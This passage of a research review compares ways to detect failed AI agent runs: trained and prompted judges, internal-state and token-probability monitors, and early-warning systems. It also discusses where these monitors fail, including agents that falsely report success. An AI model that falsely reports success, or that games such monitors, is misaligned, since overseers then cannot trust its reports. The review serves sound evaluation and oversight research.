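In customer service, where agents do fail often, the judge saves roughly 29 hours of review per thousand runs by this estimate, at 29.3% coverage. If people have to label the 2,600 training runs, the judge would need about 9,000 runs to save as much time as the labelling took. At the 15% coverage that the calibration tasks supported, it would need more than 17,000.

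### Training on other kinds of runs

A company without labels could try a judge that someone else has trained. Gan and colleagues trained judges on all but one of the sets and tested them on the one left out. On τ²-bench, the model had an AUROC of 0.798 before training and 0.794 after, so learning from thousands of web, terminal and code runs didn't help it judge customer service. Training also failed to transfer for the web-trained judge that did badly on phone runs.

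On web runs, a judge trained without any web data scored 0.902, compared with 0.897 for the untrained model and 0.922 for a judge trained with web data. It could reject 56% of runs, close to the web-trained judge's 58.5%. The untrained model could already reject 51%, so most of that ability was there before training.

Gan and colleagues then trained the judge on its own labels, which marked runs in its guaranteed rejection region as failures. On customer service, a judge already trained with supervision labelled 296 of 2,200 new runs this way, all correctly. Training on these runs raised coverage from 29.3% to 34.3%, and a second round raised it to 34.7%.

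On web runs, one round of self-training raised coverage from 57.5% to 58.5%, a gain of two test runs, and a second round cut it to 46.5%. Only 2.4% of the labels in the second round were wrong, so the drop probably happened because the judge adds only failures it can already detect easily, which makes the training data lopsided. The method used 175 labelled web runs for calibration, although Gan and colleagues describe the web result as needing no training labels from the new domain. For the customer-service judge trained only on other sets, the calibration runs didn't support any rejections, so self-training couldn't start.

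Transfer looks much better in *TrajAD*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took 31,742 good runs in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation and simulated household tasks, and made a faulty copy of each. A program changed one step, and a language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the error had happened. A third of the faulty runs fail at the task, a third waste steps, and a third carry on when the agent should have stopped.

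They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on these runs and compared it with untrained models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faulty and normal runs. The last column is the share of faulty runs for which a model found the exact step and quoted roughly the right text:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Fault located |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.7 | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2 | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 | 5.8% |
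| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 81.8 | 53.8% |

Training improved the judge's detection by 11 points and greatly improved its ability to locate the fault. When Liu and colleagues left the household tasks out of training, the judge still scored 83.1 on them, compared with 83.8 when it had trained on them and 70.9 with no training. Its ability to locate faults transferred less well, falling from 53% to 38% when those tasks were left out.

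However, Liu and colleagues built the data in a way that gives a trained judge a shortcut. A normal run comes from one source throughout, but in a faulty run a different model takes over at the error. A judge could learn to detect the change in writing style. This would also lead it to the right step, and would work just as well on household tasks. Models not trained on this data wouldn't have learned this cue. Liu and colleagues didn't test for this, for example by having the same model rewrite the endings of good runs.

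The study also can't settle whether training beats prompting a stronger model, because its largest untrained model has 8 billion parameters. Doubling the size from 4 to 8 billion parameters didn't help, with or without training, but that is only weak evidence about frontier models.

### Code repair with more data

Gan and colleagues call code repair "judge-blind" because the hidden tests that decide the outcome never appear in the run. Their judge reached only 0.645 after supervised training, and a second set of code runs gave similar results. They concluded that the domain limits performance and that no judge would do much better.

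That conclusion now looks too strong. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter judge on about 119,000 coding runs with known test results. They first had GPT-5.5 compare about 5,000 pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explain what made the difference. They trained the judge on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining runs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

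On 43,445 runs for new issues, the model's accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after training on the explanations and 78% after reinforcement learning. About 66% of the runs had succeeded, so approving every run would also have been about 66% accurate. The final judge approved 85% of the successful runs and caught 64% of the failed ones, while the untrained model caught almost none of the failures.

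Some of these runs come from SWE-rebench, a collection of software issues that also supplied Gan and colleagues' main code set. Both studies used runs from the OpenHands agent software. On the SWE-rebench runs, Hu and Chong's judge approved 79% of the successes and caught 77% of the failures. These verdicts alone give an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.645 for the smaller judge's full range of scores.

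This isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents that produced the runs may differ. But the larger judge had two clear advantages, since it trained on many times more runs and could read up to 64,000 tokens of each, while the smaller judge trained on at most 5,120 tokens per run. Code runs are long, and an agent's own tests or error messages can reveal a bad repair if the judge sees them.

The improvement was uneven. On runs from another source, R2E-Gym, the final judge was right 62% of the time, less than the 68% it would have scored by approving every run. Reinforcement learning also took a lot of computing power, running for 533 hours on 128 processors.

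Hu and Chong didn't test any frontier models. Their large trained judge reached a balanced accuracy of 75%. The closest figures for frontier models come from Li's study, where the median judge error rates on SWE-bench patches work out to a balanced accuracy of about 60% for GPT-5 mini, 62% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 69% for GPT-6 Sol. The trained judge may be better, but Li's judges saw only the finished patch and worked on different issues, and nobody has compared them directly.

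### Why the τ²-bench results conflict

Advani found that no judge scored above 0.64 on τ²-bench, while Gan and colleagues reported 0.79 to 0.85 for frontier judges on the same benchmark. The two studies count different failures, use different judge models and scoring methods, and evaluate runs from different agents.

The choice of failures can explain most of the gap. Advani's 0.64 is for false successes alone, and Gan and colleagues included every failure. Advani's judges also gave honest failures a higher failure score than false successes in 70% to 82% of pairs. From these figures, we can estimate how well they would have separated honest failures from true successes. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, then

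$$A_{\text{honest}} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{false}}) + \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

Here $A_{\text{false}}$ is the AUROC for false against true successes, and $q$ is the share of pairs in which the honest failure scores higher than the false success. With $A_{\text{false}} = 0.64$ and $q$ between 0.70 and 0.82, the AUROC for honest failures is between 0.81 and 0.90. Advani's data had about 45 false successes for every 55 honest failures, so the best judge would have had an overall AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78.

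Gan and colleagues' runs probably contain an easier mixture of failures. The airline and retail domains together have about 165 tasks, so if all 421 tasks come from the published benchmark, at least 60% are telecom. In Advani's data, only 3% of telecom failures were false successes. If failures are spread across domains in the same proportions as tasks, then, excluding ambiguous cases, about a quarter of Gan and colleagues' failures would be false successes. Advani's best judge would then score between 0.77 and 0.83 on this mixture, a range that includes GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.794.

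The untrained 4B judge supports this explanation. It scored 0.798 on these runs, so reaching 0.8 doesn't require a powerful new model.

Newer models seem to help, though. In Im's comparison, GPT-4.1 had 62% agreement with human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 74%. Adding the policy to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement to 58%, below GPT-4.1's.

Li tested judges on the original τ-bench, which has no telecom tasks. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, had error rates that correspond to an AUROC of about 0.81 under the same bell-curve assumption. This is still well below the trained judge's 0.903, although the agents and tasks were different.

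The data aren't enough to isolate the effect of how a judge's score was obtained. Gan and colleagues found a large effect for Sonnet 5 on web runs, but on τ²-bench they obtained each frontier judge's scores in only one way. Advani's judges did no better when told to go through the conversation turn by turn. Naagarajan and Streif tried two ways of obtaining scores from a smaller judge on τ-bench, and both did worse than guessing.

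The effect of the agents is just as hard to isolate. Li found that three of the four judges accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed conversations 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's failures on the same tasks, so the choice of agents can matter. Gan and colleagues don't name the agents behind their τ²-bench runs, so those runs can't be compared directly with Advani's.

The same caution applies to trained monitors. Gan and colleagues' 4B judge reached 0.903 on all failures, and Advani's word-counting classifier reached 0.849 on false successes from unseen tasks, but neither team tested the other's method on its own runs. The judge may score well because it captures more of the conversations' meaning, or because it relies on the same telltale phrases that a classifier can count with much less compute.

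## How do monitors built on run statistics or internal states compare?

A monitor can look for failed runs without interpreting the conversation. It can count the agent's steps, look for patterns in the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, or compare the agent's internal states (the numbers inside its network) with those from successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif found that internal states separated failed customer-service runs from successful ones better than run length did, and far better than a zero-shot judge. The advantage over run length is fairly small, and the advantage over judges may not hold for a better judge than the one they tested.

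### Run length

Their agent, Llama-3.1-8B, attempted each of τ-bench's 165 tasks four times. These are the AUROCs for detecting the 596 failures among its 660 runs:

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated calls and messages | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
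| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-24B judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

A small language model turns the agent's messages into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, and the run's score is the distance between its embedding and the average embedding for successful runs.

The column for all runs is misleading on its own, because 46 of the 200 airline runs succeeded but only 18 of the 460 retail runs did. Simply labeling every retail run a failure and every airline run a success would give an AUROC of 0.73, higher than step count's 0.716. The separate airline and retail columns avoid this problem, although the retail figures are imprecise because they rest on only 18 successes. Step count nearly matches the internal states on airline runs, where failing agents work longer before they give up. It does much worse on retail runs, where failed transcripts are slightly shorter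 than successful ones.

Run length is an unstable signal for coding agents too. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents and finds that each one's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Part of this gap arises because harder tasks produce longer runs whatever the outcome, and agents fail more often on those tasks. Comparing different agents on the same task gives the opposite result, with longer runs for the agents that succeed. A length threshold shared by several agents could therefore wrongly flag those that succeed by working longer.

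### Distance from successful runs

The internal monitor scores a run by its largest $z_t$, the standardised distance between the agent's internal state at step $t$ and the internal states of successful runs. It takes the state from the network's last layer. An ordinary step scores about 1. If a tenth of the numbers in the state were three standard deviations from their means and the rest were ordinary, the step would score about 1.34.

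Because the score is a maximum, longer runs have more chances to score high. When Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for transcript length, the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so more than a third of the improvement over guessing overlapped with length. In their main statistical tests, the internal-state score clearly beat transcript length and the text embedding, but those tests didn't include step count, the strongest simple baseline. The 95% interval for step count, 0.65 to 0.78, overlaps with the interval for internal states, 0.71 to 0.86.

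In 530 of the 596 failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer over without ever making a change that put the goal out of reach. Many other failed runs contained a tool error, which is a visible sign of trouble. Naagarajan and Streif therefore dropped every run with a tool error from a pool that included some earlier runs. On the remaining 73 failures and 62 successes, the AUROC was 0.624, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.72, which is the better guide to performance on failures that leave no obvious trace.

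Internal states can reveal errors that look normal in the text. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items from order #W0000000, a placeholder it had never looked up. The call looked like an ordinary exchange request, but the internal state was far from normal. But the internal-state monitor missed an airline run in which the agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a person, which the text embedding caught.

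The text-embedding monitor's performance depends on which model plays the customer. Its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o in that role but 0.547 with an open Qwen model, while the internal monitor scored 0.781 and 0.810, respectively. This suggests that a text monitor tuned on simulated customers could get much worse with real ones.

Internal states beat the text embedding in six of seven tests on arithmetic and financial questions. They did less well against transcript length, with four wins, one tie and two losses. For the same Llama agent on school mathematics problems, transcript length had an AUROC of 0.76 and internal states had 0.65, although that test had only 100 runs.

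### The judge on the same runs

The Mistral judge gave every run a failure score of 100 except for 20, which got 0 and had all failed. No failure outscored a success, and 576 of the 596 failures tied with every success, which gives an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{576}{596} \approx 0.483$$

Naagarajan and Streif suspected that the crude scores left out useful information, so they asked for a yes-or-no verdict and used the token probability of the failure answer as the score. This produced 642 distinct scores, but the AUROC fell to 0.433. Its 95% interval, 0.358 to 0.501, just includes 0.5, so the judge may have been no worse than guessing, but it clearly wasn't useful. On average, it gave successful runs a 95.5% chance of having failed, slightly higher than the 93.7% it gave failed runs.

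The paper draws cautious conclusions from this result because the judge was a single mid-size model, compressed to four-bit precision and given one prompt, and it couldn't inspect the database that determined the outcome. The internal monitor couldn't inspect the database either, yet it did better than the judge, so the runs did contain some evidence of failure.

A stronger judge might have found that evidence. On the original τ-bench conversations in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Claude Opus 5.5's error rates corresponded to an AUROC of about 0.81, slightly above the internal monitor's 0.787. Those conversations came from much more capable agents than the ones the internal monitor was tested on, so the two figures don't show which method is better. But they are a reason to be cautious about concluding that internal states beat judges in general.

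### Hard tasks and failed runs

A monitor can have a high AUROC because it gives higher scores to difficult tasks, even if its scores don't separate failed from successful attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A monitor that gives every attempt at the easy task 0.1 and every attempt at the hard one 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

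The effect is just as strong on whole benchmarks. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute AUROC involved different tasks or different agents. A scorer that used only each agent's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945.

Naagarajan and Streif's test is open to the same objection. Each success has at most three failed attempts at the same task to compare with, so at most 0.5% of their pairs compare attempts at the same task. Their procedure could also help the monitor recognise tasks, because when they scored a successful run, they left that run out of the reference but kept the other successful attempts at the same task. In smaller tests with one attempt per task, the monitor scored 0.799 on airline runs and 0.473 on retail runs, but those sets contained only nine and five successes, too few to settle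 the matter.

A monitor that only detects how hard a request is can help a team choose which runs to review, since runs on hard requests are more likely to have failed. But it won't help the team choose the better of two attempts at the same request.

### Using internal states in practice

The internal monitor needs access to the agent's neural network, so it suits companies that run an open model themselves. Scoring a run takes about a millisecond or less. In one test, the monitor lost little accuracy with a reference of only five successful runs. Its AUROC also didn't drop when 30% of the supposedly successful runs in the reference had failed.

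A new agent needs a new reference, because its internal states have a different meaning and often a different length. Smaller changes matter less. When the same airline agent chose its words more randomly, the AUROC was 0.793 with the old reference and 0.814 with a refitted one. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend a separate reference for each domain.

To check whether labelled failures would help, they trained a logistic regression on the internal states from an earlier set of 165 runs with 21 successes. Its AUROC was 0.793, about the same as the distance score's 0.781 when each successful run was left out of the reference it was measured against. The distance score's higher figure of 0.842 comes from a test that left those runs in. Since 21 successes are very few for a model with 4,096 inputs, the test can't show that labels are useless. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes trained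 to predict failure from internal states had AUROCs above 0.92 for one small agent on simulated shopping tasks.

False alarms remain a problem at realistic failure rates. A monitor that combines internal states with the text embedding and tool errors has a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. By the same base-rate formula, internal states alone would have a precision of about 0.23 and 0.05. Cutting the share of good runs that the combined monitor flags from 10% to 5% raises its precision to 0.38 and 0.10 but lowers its recall from 63% to 58%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to order runs for review. The scores are distances rather than probabilities, and the study measures only how well they rank runs, so it provides no evidence on calibration.

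### Patterns in the agent's token probabilities

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, set out to produce calibrated probabilities. They use the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to tokens as it wrote, from which they compute 48 features for each run:

- 19 describe how confidence changes, such as the difference between the first and last steps or the largest drop from one step to the next.
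- 14 describe the first and last steps on their own, including how confident the model was and how much its confidence varied from token to token.
- 10 describe how steady these measures are over the whole run.
- 5 describe its size, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

A logistic regression trained on runs with known outcomes predicts the probability of success from the features. A reduced version adds a penalty that sets many weights to zero, leaving an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

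Using the whole run helps because the last step can look safer than the run was. If a task needs five things to go right, each with an independent 90% chance, the chance that all five do is only 59%. A monitor that uses only the last step would estimate 90%.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the model separately on eight benchmarks, with at most 500 runs each. Most contain questions or mathematics problems that the agent answers with the help of tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the answers with reference answers to supply the labels, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. The table shows the agent's own stated confidence, the average token probability of its last step after temperature scaling, and the reduced model:

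| Benchmark | Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | Reduced model | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | Reduced model | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
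| | Last step, rescaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | Reduced model | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The trained model has the best figure in every comparison, but its largest gain, on the very hard expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, is the least impressive. The baselines' figures imply that the agent answered only about 10% of these questions correctly. Predicting a 10% chance of success for every run would give a Brier score of about 0.09 and an ECE near zero, which matches the trained model. Temperature scaling can't correct overconfidence this large, so most of the gain on this benchmark comes from learning that the agent usually fails. The AUROC gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the features carry information about individual runs.

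The benchmark closest to ordinary agent work is GAIA, whose 165 tasks require browsing, reading files and combining tools. On GAIA, the reduced model had an ECE of 0.142, a Brier score of 0.233 and an AUROC of 0.686. A model trained on the other seven benchmarks had a lower ECE, 0.118, and Zhang and colleagues present this as a step toward a calibrator for all agents. But its Brier score was 0.245, close to the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

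Ranking sometimes carried over to a new benchmark when calibration didn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, a reduced model trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an AUROC of 0.645, the same as a model trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself. But its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the other model. The agent succeeds much less often on Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, so correcting for the base rate would probably remove some of that error.

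Mixing benchmarks also raises the AUROC in the way Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues' full model scored between 0.62 and 0.79 on each of seven benchmarks, but 0.843 when they were combined. The five features that describe the size of a run reached 0.783 on their own. The model can score well on mixed benchmarks by recognising which one a run comes from.

This monitor needs labelled runs and token probabilities, which rules out Claude and many other commercial models. It doesn't need internal states, and it takes milliseconds to run. Zhang and colleagues don't test a separate judge that reads the finished run.

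### The agent's own confidence

Stated confidence can be a much stronger baseline than it was in Zhang and colleagues' study. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer research questions with web search and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The last step's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 across 15 model-benchmark combinations. On Humanity's Last Exam, its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.614 for stated confidence and 0.644 for their trained model.

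The two studies used different models and selections of questions, so the gap has several possible causes. The result still weakens the case for training a monitor on token probabilities before trying the simpler method. Li and colleagues also tested several measures based on token probabilities, which usually ranked finished runs less well than the stated number did.

A research agent may have evidence that it never found a convincing answer. An agent that wrongly treats a booking as cancelled has less evidence of failure, so the same method might do worse on false success. The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration.

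### Failures made by rules and by GPT-5

Some of the highest scores for monitors come from studies that use definitions of failure that make it easier to detect. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded runs by two systems of cooperating agents, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They varied the requests, the models and the quality of the instructions but inserted no faults, so the failures arose naturally. They labelled a run anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. The labels don't record whether the answer was right.

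An assistant that looks up two share prices with two calls to the same tool is anomalous under the last rule, even if it reports both correctly. The most important of the monitors' 16 features include the number of tool calls, total steps and different steps. A monitor can largely reconstruct the rule about repeated calls from these counts, which helps explain why boosted trees trained on the labels reached 98% accuracy on the stock-market runs and 95% on the writing runs. Flagging every run would have been right on about 62% and 64%, respectively.

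A second monitor, SVDD, learns a boundary around normal runs and flags runs that fall outside it. It reached 96% and 90% without training on anomalous runs, although Pathak and colleagues used labelled anomalies to choose its settings. On the stock-market test runs, the boosted trees missed 13 of the 438 anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Many of the misses were short runs that took an unexpected path without repeating a call or causing an error. The study does not compare the monitors with a judge. It reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but not AUROC or calibration.

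*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compares a trained monitor with judges on the same runs, but its main test uses synthetic failures. GPT-5 created these by inserting one to three bad steps into good sequences. In a telecom example, it added a search for new apps and a check for tower maintenance to a list of account changes. The monitor trains on 5,752 good sequences, although Advani used synthetic faults to set the alarm threshold. One part of the network learns which sequences fit which tasks. Another learns to rebuild good sequences from a compressed summary, so it makes larger errors on unusual ones. The monitor needs only the text of the task and the steps.

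On these planted faults, the monitor had an F1 of 0.92. Among the zero-shot judges, Gemini Flash 1.5 scored 0.95, GPT-4o mini 0.92 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.85. In both examples that Advani prints, the faulty sequence is two steps longer than the original, so a simple step count, which the study doesn't include as a baseline, might have caught many of the faults.

Two outside collections, one from security tests and one from multi-agent systems, contain failures that GPT-5 didn't create. The monitor flagged 86% and 92% of them, respectively, compared with 91% and 100% for Gemini. Neither collection contains good runs, so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100% on both. Advani measures neither AUROC nor calibration. The monitor's clearest advantage is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per run, compared with 557 to 735 for the judges that Advani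 called over the internet.

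## Can judges or monitors warn of failure before a run ends?

Both trained monitors and prompted judges can warn of failure to some extent, as they rank unfinished runs better than chance. In the most direct comparison, a zero-shot judge does far worse than a trained monitor, but this mostly tests whether the judge has information about when runs usually end. Much of the trained monitors' success also seems to come from recognising hard tasks rather than detecting that an attempt is going wrong.

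An unfinished run has no outcome yet, so a judge can only estimate the chance that it will fail. Suppose the airline agent has looked up the customer's booking but hasn't called `cancel_reservation`. In a finished run, the missing call would mean failure, but halfway through, the agent may not have got to it yet. If 40% of runs that begin this way fail, the best forecast a judge can make is a 40% chance of failure.

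A warning also has to come while someone can still act on it. If the agent has already cancelled the wrong ticket, an alarm is too late, even if half the conversation remains.

### From a step to a risk score

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a monitor that updates its estimate after every step. It works as follows:

1. A parser turns the step into a record with fixed fields, including the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model proposed the parsing rules once for each benchmark, so scoring needs no model calls.
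2. The record becomes a list of 4,096 word weights, computed much like those in Advani's text classifier.
3. A small network turns the weights into probabilities for 16 types of event (32 on one benchmark). The types have no preset meaning, and training shapes them to help predict failure.
4. A recurrent network combines these probabilities with a short numerical summary of the earlier steps and outputs a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1.

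The training data need only the final outcome of each run. Huang and colleagues choose a warning horizon $H$ and train a separate monitor for each one. For a run of $T$ steps, the correct answer after step $t$ is

$$p_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run fails and } T - t \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $H = 3$, only the last four points of a failed run count as positive, including the finished run. With $H = \infty$, every point in a failed run is positive, so the monitor predicts eventual failure.

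In one τ²-bench run, a customer's phone couldn't send picture messages. The agent repeated several repairs but left the phone on a 2G network. The three-step monitor raised an alarm at step 13, seven steps before the agent gave up. The alarm was four steps too early according to the training labels, but the extra warning made it more useful.

A simpler network that averages the word weights of all steps so far, ignoring their order, did at least as well as the recurrent network in 15 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. The order of steps helped mainly at horizons of five steps or fewer. The event types slightly lower the monitor's AUPRC, but they let Huang and colleagues draw each run as a path through a small diagram that a person can inspect.

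### An alarm threshold from successful runs

The monitor raises an alarm the first time its risk score reaches a threshold. Like Naagarajan and Streif, Huang and colleagues base it on the highest score in each successful run, using $n$ runs that weren't part of the training data. They sort these maxima from low to high, $m_{(1)} \le \dots \le m_{(n)}$, and compute

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

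where $\alpha$ is the allowed false-alarm rate, here 10%. The threshold is the next number above $m_{(k)}$ that the computer can represent. On τ²-bench, $n$ is 718 and $k$ is 648, so at most 70 of the 718 runs would have triggered an alarm.

If new successful runs are drawn in the same way as these, each has at most a 10% chance of triggering an alarm. That limit applies to the average over all the sets of calibration runs a team might have drawn, so the rate for the team's actual threshold can be higher than 10%. By contrast, Gan and colleagues' rejection guarantee holds for the chosen threshold with 95% confidence.

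The false-alarm rate on new τ²-bench runs was above the 10% limit at all six horizons in all three training runs, with averages from 10.8% to 13.1%. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, at least one training run exceeded the limit at every horizon. The average on WebArena stayed below the limit.

These overshoots don't refute the guarantee. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, chance alone would typically move the measured false-alarm rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and by more if attempts at the same task are similar. All 18 τ²-bench monitors used the same runs, so their agreement is weak evidence of a systematic error. Still, a team that can tolerate no more than 10% false alarms should set its target below 10%.

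### The three-step comparison with a zero-shot judge

Huang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge unfinished runs, without training it or giving it examples. The judge read the task and all steps so far, then estimated the chance that the run would fail within the next three steps. SkillsBench, the fourth benchmark, tests agents that receive written instructions for different kinds of work.

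The first three rows of this table show the published AUPRCs and the base rates, which are what guessing would score. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts for two imaginary scorers:

| Scorer | WebArena | τ²-bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | 0.836 | 0.699 | 0.591 | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 0.396 | 0.080 | 0.107 |
| Guessing | 0.298 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.070 |
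| Knows which runs will fail, but not when they end | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Knows when runs end, but not which will fail | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that zero-shot judging falls well short. It does on this target, but the fourth row shows that the target has little to do with recognising failure. On SkillsBench, about 77% of the unfinished runs eventually fail, but only 8.7% are within three steps of the end. A judge that knew every outcome in advance and gave all the failing runs the same high score would have a precision of 0.087 / 0.769, or about 0.11. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than such a judge would on three of the four benchmarks.

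Knowing when runs end helps far more. On SkillsBench and TerminalBench, a scorer given the exact end of each run, but no information about which runs fail, would beat PrefixGuard. A trained monitor can learn from thousands of past runs how they usually end. The judge's prompt gave the current step number and the three-step horizon, and explained that a failing run counts only if its end is near. It didn't give the usual length of a run or the maximum number of steps.

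The judge's scores are also imprecise because they come from only 200 unfinished runs per benchmark. At the base rates in the table, those runs include about 60 positives on WebArena, 17 each on τ²-bench and SkillsBench, and 14 on TerminalBench. The τ²-bench score of 0.396 has a standard error of roughly 0.12. PrefixGuard's lead is too large to be due to chance alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

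Unlike the judge, PrefixGuard had also trained on other attempts at every task in the test. Testing how well they predict eventual failure would remove the timing problem. Huang and colleagues report PrefixGuard's AUPRC for eventual failure (0.953, 0.855, 0.967 and 0.963, in the table's order), but they don't report a judge's score.

### The trade between early warning and recall

Recall here is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm before the last step. Lead is the share of the run that remains when the alarm sounds, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

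| Benchmark | Horizon | Recall | Lead | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| | Eventual failure | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| τ²-bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| | 12 steps | 86.2% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| | Eventual failure | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74.1% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| | 24 steps | 54.9% | 27.2% | 7.9% |
| | Eventual failure | 69.6% | 56.0% | 10.1% |
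| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96.4% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| | 37 steps | 80.8% | 47.7% | 11.1% |
| | Eventual failure | 87.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% |

On three of the benchmarks, monitors that warn earlier have lower recall. On τ²-bench, the monitor for eventual failure gives more than three times the lead time of the three-step monitor, but it misses about 12% of failures, while the three-step monitor misses almost none. Huang and colleagues suggest that longer horizons add positive examples from so early in the run that they show little sign of trouble, which makes a good threshold harder to find. On WebArena, both recall and lead time rise with the horizon.

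On the test runs, 34% of which failed, about 80% of the alarms from the τ²-bench monitor for eventual failure would be correct. In a service where 5% of runs fail, only 30% of its alarms would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

The near-perfect recall at three steps deserves some suspicion. PCA, a much simpler method that only looks for unusual counts of actions, caught every failed run on τ²-bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench, with false-alarm rates of 7% to 10%. This implies an AUROC of at least about 0.9, as good as Gan and colleagues' trained judge on finished τ²-bench runs and better on terminal runs. PCA's alarms came very late, with a lead of only 4% to 8%, so perhaps the records of failed runs have something distinctive near the end, such as the way the software logs a run that it cuts off. PrefixGuard could be detecting the same clue, which might not appear in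 a live service.

### Judges that predict eventual failure

Li and colleagues, who studied the confidence of research agents, also tried an outside judge. GLM-5.1 read unfinished runs by another model, GLM-4.7, on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It assessed the risk of failure from signs such as repeated unsuccessful searches, without seeing later steps or the correct answer. These are the AUROCs for eventual failure:

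| Share of the run completed | Outside judge | Agent's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| 30% | 0.663 | 0.584 |
| 50% | 0.680 | 0.560 |
| 70% | 0.727 | 0.584 |
| 90% | 0.767 | 0.701 |
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.933 |

The outside judge predicts failure better than the agent does until the last step, when the agent's confidence becomes much more informative. An AUROC of 0.68 halfway through is useful for deciding which runs to watch, but too low for stopping runs automatically. This was a small illustrative experiment with one judge, one agent and one benchmark. A live monitor also couldn't tell when a run was half finished.

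*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that gave judges more help. After every turn, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the chance that the run would eventually fail. Each prompt contained five successful and five failed examples, so the judges weren't zero-shot, and the researchers chose the prompt's wording by testing candidates on 50 labelled runs. They compared the best judge for each dataset with a small monitor trained on final outcomes.

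Two of the five datasets contain agent runs, one from AppWorld and one from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Ignoring timing, the judge was about as accurate as the trained monitor on AppWorld (78.5% against 78.8%) and more accurate on ALFWorld (96.6% against 94.3%). Baidya and colleagues also scored accuracy and earliness together, by averaging the best accuracy each method could reach by every possible deadline, from the start of the run to the end. The monitor scored higher on this measure, with 0.744 against 0.719 on AppWorld and 0.896 against 0.846 on ALFWorld.

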